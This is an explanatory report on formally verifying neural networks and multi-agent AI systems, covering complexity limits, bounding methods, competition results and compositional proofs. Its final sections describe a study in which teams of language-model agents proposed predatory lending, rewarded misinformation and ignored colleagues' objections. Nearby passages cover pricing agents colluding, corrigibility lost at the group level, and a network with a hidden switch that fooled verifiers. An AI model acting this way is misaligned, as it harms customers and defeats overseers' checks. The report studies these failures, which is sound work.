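*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by the same researchers, covers several agents that combine neural perception with coded rules. The properties it verifies describe what a group of agents can achieve, such as "robot 1 can keep the junction safe at step k, whatever the others do". For a bounded number of steps, this problem also lies between PSPACE and coNExpTime, and its exact class is open. If each of K agents and the environment has up to b choices, a state has up to b^(K+1) successors. Ten robots with five moves each have almost ten million joint moves at every step, without counting the environment's choices. When the number of agents is not fixed in advance, the researchers could not show that even bounded safety remains in coNP, because they do not know whether an unsafe system always has a violation that starts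 from a state with a short description.

### The cost of hidden information

Planning becomes much harder when agents cannot see everything. If a single agent sees the full state of a finite world, finding its best plan is in P. If it sees only part of the state and has a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is NEXP-complete for two agents who share a goal but have separate partial views, which puts it outside P whether or not P equals NP.

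Suppose that two robots can be in 1,000 joint states and have ten moves left, with five options for each move. If both robots see the full joint state, the best joint move depends only on that state and the number of moves left. A planner can work backwards from the last move, comparing 25 joint moves in each state at each step, or about 250,000 in total. Now suppose that each robot sees only "clear" or "blocked" before each move. Its plan must give a move for each of the 2,046 sequences of observations it might have had, so one robot has 5²⁰⁴⁶ possible plans, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The planner also can't choose a move for each sequence separately, because robot 1's best move after "clear, blocked" depends on what robot 2 will do, which in turn depends on observations that robot 1 doesn't have.

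If there is no limit on time and the agents remember everything, their histories grow forever. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea proved in 2011 that it is then undecidable whether a group of agents has a joint strategy that guarantees a given goal, because agents that must coordinate without seeing each other's histories can encode an unlimited computation. If the agents have no memory, the problem is decidable in a finite world, because there are finitely many strategies to try.

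Neither result applies directly to a fleet that has finished training, because its policies are fixed and the verifier only has to work out what they do, not search for a joint plan. Hidden information makes verification computationally demanding when some policies are unknown, for example if a retailer asks whether agents from three different vendors could together issue a forbidden refund. A verifier can avoid the extra computation by assuming that the unknown agents see everything. If the rule holds under that assumption, it holds for the real agents. But the verifier will also raise false alarms about plans that agents with partial views could never coordinate.

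### Arbitrary systems and chosen ones

Rice's theorem rules out a single verifier for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, a one-line proof shows that an agent that replies "no refunds today" to every message obeys the refund rule. Melo and colleagues make the same point about more useful systems. If a developer starts with components that have the required property and combines them only in ways that preserve it, the result has the property too, and there are infinitely many such systems. In one of their designs, a filter after the model replaces any output the judge rejects with a default the judge accepts.

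Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) warns that some impossibility theorems have implicit assumptions that limit their use. Yet it concludes that results like Rice's theorem rule out 100% guarantees of security. That conclusion is too strong if it refers to guarantees about individual systems.

Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easy to verify. He defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. A guarantee for the refund team must cover the worst message a customer could send, but the complexity theorems concern a different worst case, the system that is hardest to verify, which a retailer does not have to use.

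This reply is more convincing for hand-written code than for trained networks. A programmer can write code with the proof in mind, whereas ordinary training selects weights for performance, regardless of how hard they are to verify. Melo and colleagues do not explain how to build a capable language model out of proved components. Their filter also needs a judge function, which already exists for refund destinations but not for "legitimate wishes". Bergsträßer and colleagues say that transformers still mostly cannot be verified in practice, despite a decade of progress on simpler networks. The theorems do not rule out a checkable language model, but nobody has yet shown that one would be competitive.

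### Requiring systems to halt

Melo and colleagues also propose that every AI system be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of tokens meets this requirement, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not. They suggest adding a global step counter that forces the agent into a final state. According to them, guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable.

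Even if an agent always halts, checking whether it obeys a rule can still be undecidable when its inputs are unbounded. Suppose that, on receiving order number n, an agent runs M on i for n steps. If M has not halted by then, the agent handles the order properly. Otherwise, it pays a forbidden refund. This agent always halts, but it obeys the rule on every order only if M never halts on i. The inputs must therefore be bounded as well, as they are in Melo and colleagues' example, a neural network that takes inputs of L bits. A checker can try all 2^L of them.

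They acknowledge that this is intractable. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10²⁴⁰. They suggest designing for a limit of about 2⁸⁰ steps, but a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take 38 million years to complete them. Verification becomes feasible when structure lets one calculation cover many inputs at once. Melo and colleagues give the example of a ReLU network, which divides its inputs into regions and is linear on each, so a checker can go through the regions instead of the inputs. The number of regions can itself be exponential, which is how the NP-hardness shows up in practice.

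Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting and finite memory help only with verifying one fixed system. If a system can rewrite itself without limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether its next version will still be safe. That is a good reason to distrust a permanent certificate, but a weaker objection to verifying each new version before it goes into service. He accepts that verification can be possible for a fixed finite system. A retailer that controls its own updates can require a new check for each one.

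### Stronger claims of impossibility

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. For ReLU networks this follows from NP-hardness if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. She also claims that there is an independent barrier, because a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs and a misaligned system might differ from an aligned one only on the others. Her example is a program that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ. The program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester who tries no input between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot distinguish a program with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06.

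That is true of a tester who sees only outputs, but a verifier that reads the program can read θ from it and needs no tests. Agarwal's experiment shows that the barrier is not general. She trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to keep its output above 0.5 on a square of inputs, then used a method that calculates bounds for whole regions at a time. The method certified a region covering 49% of the square, which contains infinitely many inputs. It failed on regions of 64% and more because the bounds were loose, or perhaps because of a real violation, not because there were too few test points.

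*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and calls safe AI through machine learning logically impossible. It reports that verifying safety is coNP-complete and that for powerful AI the check could take longer than the age of the universe. The paper assumes an architecture that can represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs. Such an architecture can represent policies that are very hard to verify, but also ones that are easy to verify. The paper also assumes that the tolerable error approaches zero as capability grows without limit. Any actual system has finite capability, so under this premise its tolerable error may be tiny but is not zero.

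Yao also argues that safe policies have measure zero among all policies, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This would matter if developers picked policies at random, but a filter that blocks every forbidden refund makes the whole system safe in that respect by construction.

He mainly argues that people use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for good behaviour, and that safe training would require examples that only somebody with all the rules could supply. This argument has some force for "be helpful", which nobody knows how to specify. It fails for the junction, because programmers may be unable to write the steering policy by hand, but they can state in one line that two robots must never be inside together.

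## Proving a property of one neural network

To check a network, a verifier needs the network's weights, a region of possible inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs. For a warehouse robot's steering network, the region might contain every sensor reading that shows a neighbouring robot less than two metres ahead, and the forbidden output would be "go forward". The verifier finds an input in the region that leads to a forbidden output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time and returns "unknown".

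Since the region contains infinitely many inputs, verifiers calculate with whole ranges of values.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can have any value from 0 to 1. It has two ReLU neurons, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The claim is that y never falls below −0.5.

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, carries a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network, layer by layer:

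1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2. ReLU leaves such values unchanged, so h₁ also lies between 0 and 2.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output y is smallest when h₁ is as small as possible and h₂ as large as possible, which gives 0 − 1 = −1.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the rule for a whole layer. If the layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, the lower bound on its output is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. This multiplies each positive weight by the smallest value of its input and each negative weight by the largest.

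The bound y ≥ −1 is true but too weak to prove the claim. No input produces −1, because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, while h₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1. Interval bounds miss this because they treat h₁ and h₂ as independent.

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier turns to branch and bound and computes separate bounds for each case. Here h₁ is always on, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative, but h₂ can be on or off, so the verifier splits on h₂:

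- If h₂ is off, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.
- If h₂ is on, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y is never below 0 and the claim is true. Within each case the network is a linear formula, whose smallest value over a box is easy to find. In a larger network, the bound for a case may still be too loose after one split, so the verifier splits that case again.

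A verifier can also split the input ranges. If x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5, h₂ is at most 0.5 and y is at least −0.5. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at least −0.5. Interval bounds are therefore enough once the verifier halves the range of x₁. Splitting works well for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 input values of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image would make 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

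### Why the cases multiply

A larger network can be built by adding up the outputs of k copies of the example network, each with its own two inputs. The verifier must prove that the total is at least −0.5. Each copy has one undecided neuron, and until the verifier decides it, the lower bound for that copy is −1. A single undecided copy makes the bound for the total too low to prove the claim. The verifier must therefore decide all k neurons in every case, and since each can be on or off, there are 2ᵏ cases. Ten copies need 1,024 cases, and thirty need more than a billion.

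A person would notice that the copies are independent and check each one separately, in 2k cases altogether. This shortcut rarely works for trained networks, because their neurons share inputs and feed into one another. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, the difficulty depends heavily on how many neurons stay undecided and how much each one loosens the bound.

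### Lines instead of intervals

The CROWN family of methods keeps track of how neurons depend on the inputs. It replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one below the function and one above. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a bound written in terms of the original inputs. Terms that cancel in the network also cancel in the bound.

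In the example, z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. This is just enough to prove the claim without splitting. The claim y ≥ −0.4 is also true, but proving it would still require the split. With k copies, each undecided neuron now lowers the bound by 0.5 instead of 1, so the verifier can leave one of them undecided in every case. It then needs 2ᵏ⁻¹ cases, which is half as many as before but still exponential in k.

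A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts λ separately for each neuron to find the tightest bound. It doesn't help in this example, because the lower bound on y uses the upper line for h₂, which has no adjustable slope. Another refinement, β-CROWN, includes the conditions of each split in the same calculation, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute bounds for thousands of cases at once. The tool α,β-CROWN combines both refinements.

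A *mixed-integer encoding* hands the case analysis to a general-purpose optimisation program. For each undecided neuron h = ReLU(z), it adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z, so the neuron is on. If a is 0, the first and third force h to equal 0, so it is off. The solver looks for the smallest y over all inputs and all choices of a. In the example it would find the exact minimum, 0. Solvers usually begin by letting a take fractional values, and the largest possible h is then CROWN's upper line. For this small network, both methods therefore start from the bound −0.5, but the solver then tries whole values of a.

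Other tools, such as NeuralSAT, save work by recording which combinations of on and off neurons are impossible and skipping every later case that contains one.

### What verifiers can solve in 2026

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. It won again in 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner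 and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs.

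The overall share of 94% hides large differences between kinds of network. These are some of the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
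| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and advise a pilot which way to turn. Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks in 2017. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on these problems, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

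The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which concern small changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel. When the allowed changes are small enough, few neurons are left undecided, even in a huge network. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved, partly because their benchmark excluded problems that simple bounds could prove.

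Judging by the descriptions of the problem sets, about two-thirds of the main track concerned forms of *local robustness*, which means that a network keeps its answer throughout some neighbourhood of a given example. An image classifier, for instance, is locally robust at an image if it gives the same answer for every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel value. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A proof of local robustness does not establish that the answer is right, and it covers nothing outside the neighbourhood. For the steering network, such a proof would mean that small sensor errors cannot change the chosen move in one recorded situation.

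A few problem sets tested properties closer to what a robot's operator would want. The collision-avoidance properties specify acceptable advice for whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Each controller with a safety certificate has a second network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show, for every state within fixed limits, that the controller never leaves the marked states. These systems have only two to six state variables.

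Language models are far larger than any network in the competition. Mistral-7B, a small model by current standards, has seven billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. The largest openly available models have about a trillion.

### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. This happened once for α,β-CROWN, 94 times for NeuralSAT, and 955 times for a new tool called Agate. Agate's count was partly due to a last-minute bug in its code for writing out counterexamples. These totals include both false proofs and faulty counterexamples, though a false proof is much worse for anyone relying on a verifier for safety.

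False proofs are also harder to detect than faulty counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof can be detected only if another tool finds a real counterexample or the right answer was known beforehand. The competition therefore includes some problems with known answers. One set consists of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, much like the ones in the proof of NP-completeness, and four tools solved all of them. Another set contains counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN made its one error on this set.

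A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than any other tool. Almost none of these problems had known counterexamples, and their proposers warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect verdicts elsewhere. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are therefore a safer estimate of what is currently possible. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make false proofs much easier to catch.

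Some errors come from ordinary programming mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined an existing program that checks whether a classifier's answers are robust. The program uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. If the constant multiplied by ε is smaller than the winning class's lead, no change of size ε can alter the answer. For certain networks, a bug made the program compute constants that were far too small. Tobler and colleagues built such a network to recognise handwritten digits and found changes that altered its answer for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified.

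They then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the certifier's code is correct. On a network trained to be robust, it certified 95.74% of the test images, only 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified program. Its main drawback is the time it takes to compute a network's constants, which was 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one that classifies small colour photographs. After that, it certifies each answer in milliseconds.

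### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Most proofs describe a network that computes with real numbers, whereas a computer uses *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order therefore outputs 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. If it adds 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first, it outputs 1 in both. The order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles at once.

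*No Soundness in the Real World* describes a digit classifier with a neuron of this kind as a hidden switch. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images at one precision and on 0.11% at the other. None of the eight verifiers tested detected the switch. The researchers designed the network to fool verifiers, so the experiment does not indicate how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. But it shows that a buyer who receives a network and a proof from an untrusted supplier cannot rely on the proof alone.

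Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier itself. Tobler and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two outputs and weights of about 10⁻³⁸ and −10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers that single precision normally handles. The sign of the input determines the predicted class. The unverified certifier rounded the Lipschitz constant to 0, which would mean that the outputs are the same whatever the input. The Dafny version avoids this error by calculating with exact fractions, but its proof still assumes that the network being certified computes with real numbers.

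A margin gives some protection against rounding errors. In the worked example, the proof by cases established that y is at least 0, when it only needed to be at least −0.5, and rounding errors in such a small calculation are much smaller than 0.5. The CROWN bound was exactly −0.5, which leaves no room for error. A stronger remedy is to verify the calculation the computer actually performs. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the computer always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision. This requires control over the hardware and software, which a warehouse operator may have for a robot's onboard computer but a retailer does not have for a language model it rents over the internet.

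To allow for rounding, the competition organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a tiny amount. In principle, one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges would have to count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it exactly meets the conditions when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment.

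### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than networks made only of ReLU neurons, mainly because of attention. In an attention layer, the network gives each position in the input, or *token*, a score sⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The layer then uses these weights to average the tokens' values, and outputs the result. Every weight depends on every score, so a loose bound on one score loosens the bounds on all the weights.

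Suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 4, and the verifier's only information is that each exp(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 2. Each weight is then at least 0.2. Interval bounds use this minimum for all three weights, which gives a lower bound of 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 on the weighted average. But the weights must add up to 1, and three weights of 0.2 add up to only 0.6, so the true minimum of the average is higher.

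Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove a simple rule for finding it. The lowest average always occurs when the scores of the tokens with the smallest values are as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible. The verifier only has to find where to draw the line between the two groups. With three tokens there are four possibilities:

| Tokens with high scores | Average |
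|---|---|
| None | (0 + 1 + 4) / 3 ≈ 1.67 |
| The first | (0 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25 |
| The first two | (0 + 2 + 4) / 5 = 1.2 |
| All three | (0 + 2 + 8) / 6 ≈ 1.67 |

The exact minimum is 1.2. For K tokens, the verifier compares K + 1 averages instead of 2^K combinations of high and low scores. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better given only the range of each score.

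They used this method to certify the local robustness of small image classifiers. One of these distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and divides each image into 16 tokens. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new method certified 77.8%. For a classifier of all ten digits, the new method raised the rate only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On randomly generated attention problems, the share that the method could certify fell from 18% with four tokens to zero with 32. The bound for each softmax is exact, but the ranges of the scores are still loose, and the method ignores that some scores rise and fall together. All the models have a single transformer block, whereas language models have dozens.

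Memory is another obstacle, because a verifier has to store its lines and slopes for every open case as well as the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to split this data across two GPUs with techniques that developers use to train large models. In one version, each GPU handles half of every weight matrix. This cut the peak memory for a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but it replaced some of the CROWN bounds with interval bounds. On a deeper network, the resulting bounds were still sound, but they were off by as much as 792, which made them useless.

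The other version stores half of each matrix on each GPU and assembles the full matrix only when needed. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% for wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this version to prove a robustness property of an image classifier that was not a transformer. On a vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters, they did not complete a proof and showed only that two GPUs compute the same bounds as one. The transformer's weights take up 0.3 megabytes, but the verifier used about a gigabyte on each GPU, so dividing the weights saves almost no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future verifiers need to divide the slopes.

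Sentences, unlike images, have no obvious ε. The competition's sentence-classification problems deal with this by verifying only a small network that comes after a language model. The proposers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variations of each, from typing errors to complete paraphrases. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turned every version into a list of numbers, and the proposers drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier must show that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Of the 1,080 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 418 and refuted 662.

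A retailer could use a small classifier like this to screen customers' messages before the refund team reads them. The proof would cover the classifier's output for every message that Sentence-BERT places inside the box. It would not cover Sentence-BERT itself, which might place a new paraphrase outside the box. Some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless because no actual sentence produces those points in the box.

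Researchers have mostly turned to other guarantees for whole language models. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention statistical bounds over a distribution of prompts, and monitors that check an agent's actions against explicit rules, neither of which requires bounds on what happens inside the model.

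## When guarantees for single agents carry over to the group, and when they fail

Two warehouse robots approach a junction from different aisles. Each enters only when its sensors show that the junction is empty. For each robot, an engineer has proved that it will never share the junction with the other, assuming the other stands still. Both robots arrive at the same moment, see an empty junction, and drive in. Both proofs are valid, but their assumption is false in the warehouse, where both robots move.

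### Combining separate proofs

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is the standard way to combine proofs about separate agents. Let ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ mean "whenever the rest of the system satisfies the assumption A, agent M satisfies the guarantee G". The simplest form of the rule has two premises:

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩

⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

If both premises hold, M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy G. "True" is an empty assumption, so M₂ must satisfy A whatever M₁ does. The engineer proved the first premise with "the other robot stands still" as A, but the second premise is false because the other robot moves.

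The rule works well when the dependence runs in one direction. In the refund team, let M₁ be the agent that pays and M₂ the agent that checks requests. Software can ensure that M₁ pays only the refunds that M₂ has approved. If M₂ approves only permitted refunds, the team pays only permitted ones. An engineer can prove that M₂ approves only permitted refunds if it is a short program, but not yet if it is a language model.

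Often each agent's guarantee depends on the other's. For example, two robots might each wait until the other has crossed. Robot 1 will eventually cross if robot 2 does, and robot 2 will eventually cross if robot 1 does. Both statements are true, but using each to satisfy the other's assumption leads to the false conclusion that both robots will cross, when in fact both will wait forever.

A circle of this kind is harmless if each promise depends only on what happened earlier. Suppose that robots move at most one cell per step and start well away from the junction, and that they make these promises:

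- Robot 1 never enters the junction while robot 2 is inside.
- Robot 2 never enters while robot 1 is inside or in a cell next to the junction.

A verifier has proved each promise only for situations that can arise while the other robot keeps its own. At the start neither robot has broken a promise, so both proofs apply to the first move. If both promises have held up to some step, both proofs also cover the next move, so there is no first step at which a promise could fail. This argument does not work for the polite robots, because a promise to cross eventually does not require anything at any particular step.

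The promises must also together imply the junction rule. They do, because at the first moment when both robots are inside, at least one must have broken its promise. If one robot was already there, the other broke its promise by entering. If they entered together, robot 1 must have been in a neighbouring cell one step earlier, so robot 2 broke its promise by entering. The robots that collided had promised only to stay out of an occupied junction, and both kept that promise.

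Local proofs therefore compose if every assumption is stated explicitly, the other agents are proven to meet it, any circular dependence between guarantees passes through earlier time steps, and the guarantees together imply the group property. The agents must also have the information the proof assumes. If robot 2's view of the floor is one step old, it may enter the junction when robot 1 has just reached the neighbouring cell. The guarantee also covers only what it states, so if robot 1 breaks down beside the junction, robot 2 waits there indefinitely even though both robots meet their guarantees.

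### What trained agents take for granted

A trained controller may rely on assumptions that nobody knows about, whereas a programmer who writes a controller by hand can state what it relies on. For example, if robot 1 trained in a simulator where the other robots always braked near junctions, its network may have learned to drive straight through. This works as long as the other robots brake, but that assumption is only implicit in the network's weights.

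To apply the rule, an engineer must guess an assumption and test it with a verifier. If the guess leaves out something the network relies on, the proof fails, and the counterexample may show what was missing. If the guess is too strong, the other robots will not meet it. This trial and error is feasible for small steering networks. The alternative is to verify all the agents jointly, which avoids assumptions about one another but requires a much larger computation.

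Retraining one agent can invalidate a guarantee about the group. If the operator updates robot 2's network, the conditional proof about robot 1 is still valid, but robot 2 may no longer meet the assumption that the proof makes about it, so the conclusion about the pair is no longer proven. If that assumption is in writing, the engineer needs to recheck only robot 2. Otherwise the engineer has to start again with both robots. Fleets often run copies of a single network, so one update changes every agent and none of the proofs apply any longer. A retailer that rents its language models has even less control, because the supplier can change one agent's behaviour without knowing what the other agents rely on.

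A group can lack some properties that every agent in it reliably has. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction. Each agent might stop when told to, for instance, while the others take over its work. A group can also have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion through interactions that an audit of one agent cannot detect. Pricing agents for competing shops might each learn that cutting prices provokes retaliation, and prices would then stay high even though no agent was told to collude.

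### One model against a team of copies

Proofs about whole language models are out of reach, so the evidence about teams of them comes from experiments. The most detailed comparison of single agents and teams is *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The study compares a single agent with an "AI organization" on the same 12 tasks. An AI organization is a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal.

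Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalized companies. In one, a bank wants to make its consumer loans more profitable, and its data show that the most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who extend their loans and pay late fees. In the organization, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same kinds of roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its own proposal.

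The other two tasks were software projects. In each, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, which approved one another's code. One team built a news recommender that had to attract many views without spreading misinformation. The other built a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues designed these tasks so that no solution could fully satisfy both the business goal and the ethical one.

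The software tasks had measurable results, such as the share of misinformation among the top 50 articles. A panel of seven models from different providers scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7. The ethics rubric had eight parts adapted from Claude's constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic uses in training.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organization's, while the organization did better on the business goals. Part of the ethics gap arose because the single agent refused more often, and refusals scored almost full marks. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On the loan task, a typical single agent declined to target vulnerable customers and proposed financial health programmes. An organization proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, steering them into repeated refinancing, and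 preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

Since models may judge ethics differently from people, Shen and colleagues had human annotators rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The annotators judged what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, so cautious wording did not raise its score. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organizations. The model judges' averages for the same proposals were 0.85 and 0.42. The human ratings support the direction of the result but suggest that the model scores overstate the difference somewhat. The annotators were crowdworkers, and only one person rated each proposal, so the study did not measure how much people would agree.

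### How the teams went wrong

After reading transcripts, Shen and colleagues propose two main causes, the first of which is the division of labour. A manager who splits up a job has to copy every constraint into each part, and the ethical constraints tended to get lost. Agents with broad roles raised concerns about the proposals, while agents with narrow roles, such as financial projections or web searches, completed their assignments without considering the purpose. A single agent saw the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

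This resembles the failure at the junction. The single model's good conduct depended on the unstated assumption that it would see the whole request. An organization breaks that assumption by design. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, but here the agents passed such parts to one another while trying to do their jobs.

The second cause is that warnings did not spread. When agents in the consultancy emailed ethical objections, others ignored the emails and then left the objectors out of later messages. Agents also tended to accommodate each other, often adding caveats to a colleague's unethical suggestion but leaving it in place.

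Peer review did not solve the problem. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed an evaluation strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal anyway. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not look for conflicts with their own work. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer may even worsen the problem, because each agent can assume that another is responsible. They leave dedicated monitoring agents and organization-wide constraints to future work.

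Some of these failures may be ordinary incompetence. In another run, one agent wrote in the documentation that the recommender minimised misinformation, while another wrote a ranking formula that rewarded it. Misinformation made up 88% of the resulting top 50, compared with 20% for a single agent. That looks at least as much like a programming error as a decision to put views before truth. The harm is the same for a company that relies on the system, but better coding ability might prevent the error without any change in the agents' values.

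### Models with a smaller gap, or none

Shen and colleagues tested five models, all from 2025. Sonnet 4 gave results similar to those of Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent, gave mixed results. The table shows how far the organization's ethics score fell below the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
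| Consulting (ten scenarios) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the first two rows, the newer model almost eliminated the gap. On the news task, the gap stayed the same because single agents and organizations both improved by about 0.21. Even so, an organization of newer-model agents scored higher on that task than a single older-model agent. A buyer who wants the most ethical system may therefore gain more by upgrading the model than by choosing a single agent over an organization, but cannot infer an organization's score from a single agent's.

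The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, but the reasons are not very reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations worked badly. Claude's constitution is also a questionable standard for models that another company trained. When Shen and colleagues graded the two models against OpenAI's own published specification, differences appeared in only some scenarios, including the bank loans.

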